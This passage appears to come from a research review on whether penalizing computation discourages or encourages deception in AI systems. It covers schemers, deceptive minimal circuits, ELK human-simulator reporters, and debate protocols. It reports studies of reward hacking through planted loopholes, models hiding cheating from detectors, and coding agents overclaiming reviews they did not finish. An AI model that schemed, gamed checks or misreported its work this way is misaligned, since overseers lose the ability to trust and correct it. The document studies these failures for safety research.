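If only length counts, the short program has about a million times the weight of the long one. Counting running time as well reverses this, giving the long program about a thousand times the weight of the short one. The long program might be faster because, for example, it contains a table of results that the short one recomputes every time.

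Developers can't use an exact speed prior, because even the variant that Filan and colleagues propose takes doubly exponential time to compute. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) suggests rougher methods. A developer can start with a small network and enlarge it until it performs well, limit how many times a network can reread its own output as notes, or attach outputs to the middle layers and reward early answers. Without such methods, an ordinary network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, whatever it uses the arithmetic for.

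### How plotting uses up computation

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to do extra work that an AI that simply aims to do the task does not. It has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and it has to check whether the time has come to act and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also needs cover stories that stay consistent under examination.

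The literature review *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* compares the schemer to a worker who, while doing a job, also wonders how it will look to the boss's boss and whether it might help them take the boss's position. A worker who thinks only about the job spends no time on these questions.

Colognese argues that the penalty should apply to average computation rather than to the maximum. Suppose half of the training tasks need 100 steps and half need 1,000, and a schemer spends 50 extra steps plotting, but only on the easy tasks. The plotting raises its average from 550 steps to 575, which increases a penalty on the average, but its longest run is still 1,000 steps, so a penalty on the maximum stays the same.

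Colognese expects tests for deception to strengthen the effect, because a schemer needs extra computation to evade them. Memory should weaken it, because a schemer can work out its plan once and store the conclusion. A network that is already deceptive could also exploit a reward for early answers by leaving a key detail out of its early layers to gain more time to think.

### A tenth of a percent of the compute

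Scheming may also have an advantage in simplicity. An AI that follows instructions for their own sake needs one particular goal, whereas many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to do well in training and seek power later. Training could settle on whichever of these goals takes the fewest parameters to store. Carlsmith made a rough estimate of whether this saving outweighs the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

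To estimate how much computation a schemer's reasoning takes, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the schemer needs at least ten steps to decide to play along, and can't start on the task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation.

Carlsmith assumes that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the network. A schemer probably saves less than this, since it also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. It may save only on the parameters that point to one concept rather than another as the goal, and Carlsmith estimates that there are perhaps 50 of these.

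Carlsmith concludes that the extra compute probably outweighs the saving in parameters, because it would be strange for a 0.0001% saving in parameters to matter more in training than a 0.1% loss of compute. But the percentages measure different things, so the comparison depends on how heavily training weighs each. In the simple speed prior above, running for 0.1% longer lowers a program's weight by 0.1%, while saving a single bit doubles it. If each of the 50 parameters takes at least one bit, the schemer's weight is higher by a factor of at least 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore holds only if training weighs computation much more heavily, relative to length, than this formula does.

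That may well be how training works. The network could have used the ten steps of plotting to improve its answer, so plotting can lower its reward directly, whereas storing a slightly longer goal may not lower it at all. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network with memory would not have to repeat the decision on every input, and one that works in parallel could plot and do the task at once. Cruder influences, such as when the developer happens to stop training, may also outweigh differences this small. Carlsmith calls this tolerance "slack".

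More plotting would require more computation. A model that only pretends to be aligned can behave exactly like an aligned one, but a model that sabotages its work has to do the damage and hide it as well. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make scheming harder by putting models under time pressure or setting more convincing traps. However, a model much more capable than its overseers might still deceive them easily.

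### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Christiano's *Open question* (2018) uses circuits to examine whether deception would disappear if speed mattered above everything else. Every gate in a circuit operates on every input, so the number of gates measures computation as well as size. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent with its own aims that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves those aims.

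Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. If part of the circuit computes the answer to "Should I predict well?", one could replace that part with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and would never decide to stop predicting well. This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning may be cryptographically scrambled together with the useful work. No efficient procedure could then separate the two, even if a smaller honest circuit exists.

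In the discussion that followed, Christiano limited the argument to daemons he called downstream, which perform well because they have worked out that doing so will help them later. An upstream daemon pursues something that merely tended to produce good performance in training. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for rich food rather than a desire to have many descendants, partly because working out how to have descendants takes far more thought. An upstream daemon has no extra reasoning to remove, so it may be smaller than a circuit that pursues the intended goal.

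In 2019, Evan Hubinger gave a counterexample involving circuits that learn. A circuit must handle a collection of tasks, and in each one it receives some labeled pictures and has to label a new one. It could contain a ready-made classifier for every task, or a learning procedure that builds a classifier from the labeled pictures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ready-made classifier takes 1,000 gates and the learning procedure takes a million. The stored classifiers need only 100,000 gates for 100 tasks but ten million for 10,000 tasks, so with 10,000 tasks the circuit that learns is smaller.

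Suppose that on one of these tasks the learning procedure finds a deceptive model, which fits the examples but has other aims. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one large task that draws from them at random and requires a certain average score. The smallest circuit that reaches this score contains the learning procedure, so when it receives that task, it builds and runs the deceptive model. Requiring a small circuit produces a compact learning procedure but doesn't limit which models the procedure finds. The quickest way to search might be to try simple programs first, and the simplest ones may be deceptive.

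This shows that minimal circuits can be deceptive if learning is the most compact way to solve some set of tasks and that learning sometimes produces deceptive models. It does not give an example of such a circuit. The result also depends on counting gates rather than running time. An ordinary program can look up one entry in a huge table without reading the others, so storing the answers might remain faster than learning no matter how many tasks there are.

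The discussion of Christiano's question also includes a possible fix. If some way of penalizing computation reliably prevented deception and still allowed competitive performance, the circuit could use it in its own internal learning. A human evaluator who understood the reason for the method would trust the resulting answers more and so reward circuits that used it. It is unclear whether the method could work when applied within itself. According to *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, earlier attempts to pass the preference for speed on to an inner search ran into problems even in toy models.

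### A reporter that translates or simulates

A deceptive circuit still does the task it was trained to do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that may give false answers without planning to deceive. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

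Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator finds the facts in the predictor's internal model of the world and puts them into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

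Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing computation because simulating a person seems to require a lot of it. To answer even a simple question, the simulator has to run a person's whole process of inference, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The penalty should therefore favor the translator.

Translation may lose this advantage as the predictor grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that simulating a person's judgment takes a billion operations, and that the translator has to examine one in every thousand of the facts in the predictor's model, at one operation each. If the model contains ten billion facts, translation takes ten million operations, a hundredth as many as simulation. If it contains 10<sup>13</sup>, translation takes ten billion operations, ten times as many as simulation, because the translator has more facts to examine while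 the person's picture of the vault has stayed the same size. A compute penalty then selects the reporter that simulates the person and repeats the person's mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. Some inferences are so hard that a simulator trying its best would also need more and more computation, which the translator could avoid by reusing the predictor's results. The training data would have to include such problems, and translating would have to take less computation than any other way of solving them. An encrypted message would not work, because both reporters might be equally unable to decode it.

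They also considered penalizing the reporter for the part of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The predictor may work out early on that a thief will take the diamond, and only later what the camera will show. The translator could answer at the earlier point, while the simulator would have to wait until the predictor had computed the video. But a careful thief might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody could notice. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that stops as soon as it knows either the truth or what people will believe can then answer "safe" before an honest reporter can answer.

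Another idea was to compare answers across many situations. If two situations are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the developers have reason to be suspicious. Keeping false answers consistent across thousands of situations might take more computation than telling the truth. But the reporter only has to pass the checks that people can apply, and the computation this takes may not grow with the predictor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter might use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a world that fits the video, then answer as if that world were real. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, so is this trick. Christiano and colleagues still thought some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage in computation.

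### Extra reasoning and skipped work

A compute penalty discourages the deception of a schemer but encourages that of a human simulator. The schemer deceives strategically, doing the task competently while using extra computation to reason about why to do so and for how long. The human simulator skips the work of finding the truth and gives a false answer that takes less computation.

Colognese's argument for speed covers only strategic deception. Colognese defines misbehavior to exclude anything that contributes to good performance, reasoning that if misbehavior raises the score, the developer's measure of performance is at fault. In debate, that measure is the verdict of a judge who cannot check the work, so a falsehood that takes little computation to produce can raise the score.

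Suppose Alice has to argue that a research plan will work. Checking the plan takes 1,000 units of computation and writing the argument takes 50. Making an unchecked argument sound convincing takes 5 units, and plotting to gain power takes 10. The developer deducts 0.0001 points per unit. The figures are invented.

| What Alice does | Units of computation | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the plan and argues honestly | 1,050 | 0.1050 |
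| Checks the plan, argues honestly for now, and plots | 1,060 | 0.1060 |
| Asserts that the plan works without checking it | 55 | 0.0055 |
| Asserts that the plan works without checking it, and plots | 65 | 0.0065 |

Plotting increases Alice's deduction by 0.001 points, while skipping the check reduces it by almost 0.1. The pressure to skip the check is therefore about 100 times as strong as the pressure not to plot. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, skipping the check raises her expected score unless it lowers her chance of winning by more than about five percentage points. The deduction also doesn't reliably select against schemers, since a schemer who skips the check uses far less computation than an honest debater.

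The code-review examples divide in the same way. A compute penalty discourages Alice from making broken code convoluted, but it rewards her for writing careless code and defending it confidently. It also favors the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, which takes her very little work.

A debater can also take the human simulator's shortcut by working out what the judge will believe instead of what is true. This is harmless at the final step of a debate, because the protocols treat the judge's answer to a small question as correct. It becomes harmful higher up the tree, where the judge's impression of a large claim may be wrong.

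Gradually raising a compute limit until performance is good enough, as Colognese suggests, could make matters worse. If unchecked assertions satisfy the judge, the search will find an Alice who uses 55 units long before the limit reaches the 1,050 that an honest Alice needs. The developer might then mistake the least compute needed to persuade the judge for the least needed to solve the task.

The outcome is better when the rules prevent Alice from gaining an advantage by skipping the work, as in the full-transcript version of doubly-efficient debate. If she consistently wins against an honest Bob, she must have done the work, so a mild preference for speed mainly penalizes any reasoning she adds to it. Bob's checks would still need to be exempt from the penalty.

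A penalty on total computation cannot by itself exempt verification, because it is the same for equal amounts of scheming and verification. Colognese hopes that better interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a network, will let developers measure its computation more directly. To penalize only scheming, developers would also need those tools to show what the computation is for.

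## What thinking budgets do to honesty in language models

Experiments outside debate have tested whether language models become less honest when they compute less. Researchers have varied how many tokens a model spends thinking before it answers, how heavily training penalizes long reasoning, and how hard the task is. The training penalty most closely matches the situation of a debater trained under a compute budget, because the model can learn from it. Limiting thinking at the time of use shows only how an already trained model reacts. A harder task increases the computation that honest work requires, but it also makes honest work more likely to fail, so models may cheat more on hard tasks for reasons other than saving computation.

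### Dilemmas in which honesty loses money

The best evidence that thinking increases honesty comes from Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*. They wrote a set of dilemmas called DoubleBind, each with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the model for an analysis that a teammate produced. The model can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers also added similar costs for honesty to dilemmas from an existing collection.

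To get an immediate answer, the researchers measured the probabilities the model gave to the two options right after the dilemma. To get a considered answer, they first had the model deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no length limit. They tested six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at three thinking levels.

When answering immediately, the models favored the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty had worse consequences. Deliberation made every family of models more honest, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. Only about one immediate answer in five was deceptive, so deliberation could change at most that share to honest, and it also changed some honest answers to deceptive ones. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it deliberated, but changing its thinking level made almost no difference.

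Yuan and colleagues attribute the effect only partly to computation. They had another model predict the choice from the deliberation that preceded it. The predictions were right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest, but only about 53% of the time when it was deceptive, so the written arguments did not fully explain the decision. Often, just asking a model to deliberate switched its answer to the honest one before it wrote anything.

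The researchers' explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new deliberation or adding noise to the network's internal activity reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. The researchers picture honesty as a large region of the network's internal space and deception as small, isolated regions, so a model that keeps writing tends to drift into the honest region.

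Part of this asymmetry would appear in any model that usually answers honestly. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being honest, a second sample would reverse 80% of the deceptive answers and 20% of the honest ones. A more direct test gave mixed results. The researchers moved in small steps between the internal states that two deliberations had reached and checked whether the answer stayed the same. In Olmo 3 7B, the answer stayed the same on every path between honest states and on half of the paths between deceptive states. In Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, it stayed the same on every path of both kinds.

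DoubleBind varies how much a model thinks at the time of use, so it provides little evidence about debaters trained under a budget. The question states the honest option, so finding it takes no computation, and honesty costs only imaginary money. The experiment also measures which option a model recommends, which may differ from what it would do itself. If the stability explanation is right, longer thinking moves a model toward the answers its training made stable, and training a debater to win might make false answers stable.

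### Factual questions give the opposite result

When a question depends on memory, longer thinking often makes no difference or leads to more wrong answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 25 points for the open model gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini.

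Most of these changes came from shifts in the models' willingness to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less. In one case, it invented details as its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than giving the right one. Zhao, Hooi and Ng point out that thinking cannot supply an arbitrary fact the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

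Other benchmarks also show little benefit from a larger budget. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 made false statements 4.8% of the time both without reasoning and with a high reasoning budget, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum budget. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models made things up more often than other models, but that gpt-oss-20b did so less often at a medium thinking level than at a low one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that immediately found the right answer to trivia questions, then reasoned their way to a wrong one.

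All of these studies vary how much a model thinks at the time of use. They measure false answers, which may be honest mistakes. Their results apply to debate mainly when a claim depends on what the debater remembers. When Bob has a program or a proof to examine, he can learn something new through more computation.

### How early a model can pass the check

Cheating can take less reasoning than solving a problem. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this difference to detect cheating. They trained language models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the question, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as correct.

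The method measures effort by cutting off a model's reasoning at various points, making it answer immediately and recording the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of this reward plotted against the share of the reasoning used. A model that can already pass the check after 10% of its reasoning scores about 0.9, while one that can pass only after 80% scores about 0.2. The method flags a response as cheating when its score is above the model's average score before training.

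The researchers compared this method with a larger language model that read the full reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On mathematics with the disguised answers, their method scored almost 1.0 and the larger model about 0.7. On programming, their method scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1. The length of the reasoning did not reveal the cheating, because the models still wrote out plausible solutions.

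Wang and colleagues also made the loophole require more computation by replacing the printed answer with up to three steps of arithmetic, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. Models learned to use the plain answer within a few training steps and took longer with the disguised versions, but they eventually earned nearly the maximum reward in every case.

This experiment varies how much computation cheating takes, but does not penalize honest reasoning for the computation it uses. It suggests that if a shortcut satisfies a debate judge more reliably than honest work, training can find the shortcut even when computation is not penalized. However, the researchers planted simple loopholes, and real ones may be harder to find. The detection method also works poorly when a model can guess the answer without reasoning, as in multiple-choice questions, and many debates are about yes-or-no questions. The researchers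 expect that penalizing high detection scores during training would teach models to hide their cheating until the end of their reasoning.

### Harder tasks

Models cheat more when a task gets harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three puzzles and access to a set of files. One file contained the solution, and another showed an exploitable bug in the game. For most models and puzzles, the rate of cheating rose steadily over five levels of difficulty. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

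Because of how the researchers varied difficulty, their results can't show whether models play dishonestly to save effort or to avoid failure. They made Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so honest play takes more work. They made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which makes an honest loss more likely without adding any moves.

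*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty programming tasks and found a similar pattern. More models tended to attempt cheating on tasks with more variable scores, which the paper treats as harder. But cheating that works only some of the time would also make scores vary, so variable scores may not reflect difficulty. Neither study trained models under a budget, so they support only the weaker inference that debaters may be more likely to cheat on hard questions, where developers most need debate.

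### Reporting work that nobody did

In ordinary use, coding agents already defend unchecked code with confidence, as a debater might. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough to read in full. They counted a file as read if the model saw even one line unique to it.

The models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while models that opened every file missed 32%.

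Smyth and colleagues suggest that finishing a tedious task takes more and more work while claiming to have finished still takes little, but they did not test this explanation. One of their results does not fit a simple version of it. Models that had read nearly everything needed much less work to make the claim true, yet they made false claims about as often as models that had read less than a tenth.

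In a separate experiment, the researchers added computation by requiring models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This increased the number of complete reviews, but 83–100% of the reports on incomplete reviews still did not disclose what the models had left out.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar cases. Of the unfaithful claims it classified, 235 (69.3%) overstated how well the task had gone. After its code compiled, one agent reported that all changes were in place, although some of the controls it was supposed to change still had the old text boxes.

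These studies do not penalize agents for using computation, and no opponent disputes the agents' reports. They show that trained models often make false claims about their own work that take little computation to produce, but not that such claims would win a debate. If Bob can see the record of which files Alice opened, he could refute her claim to have reviewed every file by naming one she did not open.

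### Asking for short answers

A limit on words can favor falsehood even when it saves little computation. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, gave 17 models questions partly based on satire and misleading posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the election. A model can accept the false premise by naming a country, but rejecting it takes an explanation. Instructions to keep answers short significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

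The effect is small when questions don't contain a trap. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), asking for the most concise answer possible reduced correctness by only 1.7 percentage points. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found in a test on 50 questions that longer answers were less faithful to their source documents. When the analysis adjusted for length, the order reversed and the answers written under the "detailed" instruction scored best.

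In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) limited the reasoning as well as the answer. They added misleading hints to questions, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular option, and checked whether models changed their answers and whether their explanations mentioned the hint. Telling models to skip their thinking or keep to a token budget made their answers less consistent and their explanations less complete.

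All of these limits apply when a model is used, so they are weak evidence of what a model would learn if trained under a budget. The *Phare* result still applies to debates that cap statement length, as OpenAI's early physics debates did, because a cap favors the side whose position takes fewer words to state.

### Penalizing length in training

Many developers now train models to reason in fewer tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple form of the reward for an answer of L tokens:

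- correct answer: 1 − γL
- wrong answer: 0

Here γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer that takes 9,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.1, so an instant guess gets a higher reward on average if it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

The effect of a length penalty on accuracy depends on how the penalty works. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding one to the reward often lowers performance. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that models could sometimes cut their reasoning by 90% and still answer correctly, but warns that too strong a penalty pushes the reward for a long correct answer toward zero. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every step badly hurt results on a hard mathematics competition. Dividing a penalty unevenly among the steps, rather than evenly, reduced the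 average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with no loss of accuracy.

A badly designed length penalty can train a model to give short wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), models learned to do this because such answers received more reward than long correct ones. The training method scored each answer relative to others for the same problem, and it rewarded brevity even when all of them were wrong. Performance collapsed in every experiment that continued the compression for long enough.

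This is the most direct evidence here that penalizing computation can teach a model to abandon honest work. However, the resulting answers were plainly wrong and did not deceive anyone. A developer can fix the problem by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct, but in debate the developer has only the judge's verdict, so a short argument that fooled the judge would still be rewarded for brevity.

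#### Made-up answers

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training to shorten their reasoning. In one test, each question followed a passage that did not contain the answer. The table shows how often each model recognized that the answer was missing. L1 is a training method that gives the model a target length and deducts reward for missing it.

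| Model | Original | After L1 training | Original, told to be concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.0% | 34.6% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 60.2% | 56.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 75.8% | 79.0% | 73.4% |

Training models to a target reasoning length made the smallest one much more likely to invent an answer and the largest one slightly less likely to. But it also reduced the largest model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the model and the method, and that shorter reasoning alone does not cause it. When they trained models with a method designed to preserve safe behavior, reasoning became 19.3% shorter with much less damage.

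These results support the limited inference that a length penalty can make debaters more or less honest, even on tasks not used in training.

#### Whether the reasoning still explains the answer

A judge who reads a debater's reasoning needs it to reflect how the debater reached its answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems with a hard cap on length, a target length, or a bonus for answers shorter than others to the same problem. They then measured this faithfulness by how much a model's reasoning on one question helped other models predict its answers to similar questions.

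Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models answered less consistently. For example, before training, Olmo 3 7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the main factor. After training with a medium target length, its reasoning still named glucose, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. In the other settings, faithfulness did not fall, and one version of Qwen3-8B became slightly more faithful while writing 65% less.

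The researchers also checked whether a monitor reading the reasoning could detect improper influence on the answer. When the influence was the user's political views or other preferences, detection stayed about as good as before, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Detection got worse, mainly under the tightest budget, when a medical question included a misleading remark, such as that most doctors diagnose a particular condition. In Qwen3-8B, the share of answers in which the remark appeared to have no influence rose from 6% to 40%.

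This study is the closest match to training debaters under a budget, because its models were trained with a length penalty and its tests measured what an overseer could see. But an automatic checker graded the models' answers against the correct ones during training, so the models could not earn reward by persuading anyone of something false. The results suggest that a moderate length penalty could leave a debater's reasoning useful to a judge, while a severe one could hide what influenced the debater.

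## Whether stronger debaters help the honest side

The experiments on thinking budgets mostly tested models working alone. In a debate, both sides can use extra computation, which might help the honest debater find the flaw in a false argument but might also help the dishonest one hide it. Debate becomes more reliable as models improve only if the improvement helps the honest side more.

After OpenAI's physics debates, researchers at first kept using human debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about a text. In 2023, debates between strong human debaters helped judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. It is hard to make a human debater stronger by a measured amount, so later researchers mostly used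 language models and varied their strength.

### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to strengthen a debater is best-of-N selection. The model writes N versions of an argument, and the debater submits the one that another model expects the judge to find most persuasive. This takes about N times as much computation as writing one argument and needs no training. If arguments are drawn at random from a pool of 50, one draw produces the most persuasive argument 2% of the time, ten draws include it about 18% of the time, and twenty draws about 33%.

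Researchers usually report judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge chooses the right answer. If the debaters are copies of one model with the same N, this is also the honest side's win rate. But accuracy in these debates does not measure what happens when only the dishonest side gets more computation.

Elo ratings, the scale that chess uses to compare players, can help here if each debater has one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. The honest side's chance of winning is then

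1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(W − R)/400</sup>)

where R is the honest debater's rating for right answers and W is the opponent's rating for wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a debater using one sample has ratings of 20 for right answers and −20 for wrong ones, and that 16 samples raise these to 150 and 50. The honest side's win rates are:

| | Dishonest side uses 1 sample | Dishonest side uses 16 samples |
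|---|---|---|
| Honest side uses 1 sample | 56% | 46% |
| Honest side uses 16 samples | 73% | 64% |

In this example, extra samples help the honest side more than the dishonest side. Judge accuracy rises from 56% to 64% when both use 16 samples. But an honest debater with one sample loses most debates against an opponent with 16. To measure the honest side's overhead relative to its opponent, an experiment would have to fill in the whole table and find the budgets at which the two sides win equally often. None of the experiments below sets separate thinking budgets for the honest and dishonest sides.

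### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two debaters a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and a question about it. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge could not read the story, but software marked every quotation that matched the text. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

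Khan and colleagues had copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate each other, using the best of 16 arguments. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and the best language-model judge 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and no opponent replies. With consultancy, people chose the right answer 78% of the time and models 54%.

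In a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of best-of-N selection or self-revision, debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer. This advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings, and judge accuracy also rose with the ratings. In consultancy, by contrast, more selection helped advisers most when they were wrong, and judge accuracy fell.

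This trend is the best evidence that extra computation at inference time favors the honest side, but it partly reflects differences between the models compared. Although the tournament matched debaters with different numbers of samples, its ratings combine the effect of sampling with the effect of the model. Which model a debater used predicted its persuasiveness better than any other factor. For GPT-4-Turbo, selecting from more than 16 arguments brought no further gain.

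The honest side's advantage also depended on quotations. Judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not use the quotation system, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Judges did much better when they saw only quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments together, so freely written argument helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. When human judges chose wrongly, it was most often because the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing quotations poorly. A longer search for evidence might have helped.

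*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a similar trend when researchers improved debaters' instructions rather than sampling more arguments. Over 15 generations, they kept the instructions that won more debates, and judge accuracy on test questions rose along with the debaters' ratings.

#### Training through self-play

Unlike best-of-N selection, self-play training changes the model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by having it debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions, while the version from before self-play won 31%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, whereas an earlier attempt to train debaters had not produced a significant increase.

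Refutation seems to have contributed little to this gain. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three arrangements in which the advocates never saw each other's arguments:

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, right half of the time | 68% |
| Two opposing advisers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing advisers, side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

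Letting the debaters reply to each other added only 2 points. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. The biggest change was in the use of evidence, with the trained debater quoting almost twice as many words from the story. Self-play therefore taught debaters to present their own evidence better. There is little sign that it taught them to find flaws in an opponent's argument, which Bob needs to do when that argument is obfuscated.

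### When the judge can see the whole problem

Debaters can help a judge who cannot read the story simply by quoting it, but they have to help in some other way if the judge already has all the information. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested weak judges on questions about general knowledge, logic, science and mathematics. According to *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, debate did slightly better than consultancy in these tests, but it beat the judge's unaided answers for only one of four judges, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. The post's own experiments gave similar results. However, Arnesen and colleagues point out that the 2024 study found stronger debaters helped on reading comprehension, which suggests that hiding the text from the judge matters.

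Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a larger benefit for some models. In their setup, a proposer writes a program or solves a visual puzzle, and a critic argues either for or against the solution, whichever it chooses. A weaker judge, who sees the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is right. Because the critic may agree, neither debater has to defend a position it believes is false.

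The table compares debate with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
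| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The first and fourth pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, yet only the first pair benefited from debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks its criticism instead of summarizing it. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less on its own once a critic had spoken.

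Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. One critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if they are right, extra computation for the critic helps only when it makes the critic better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers.

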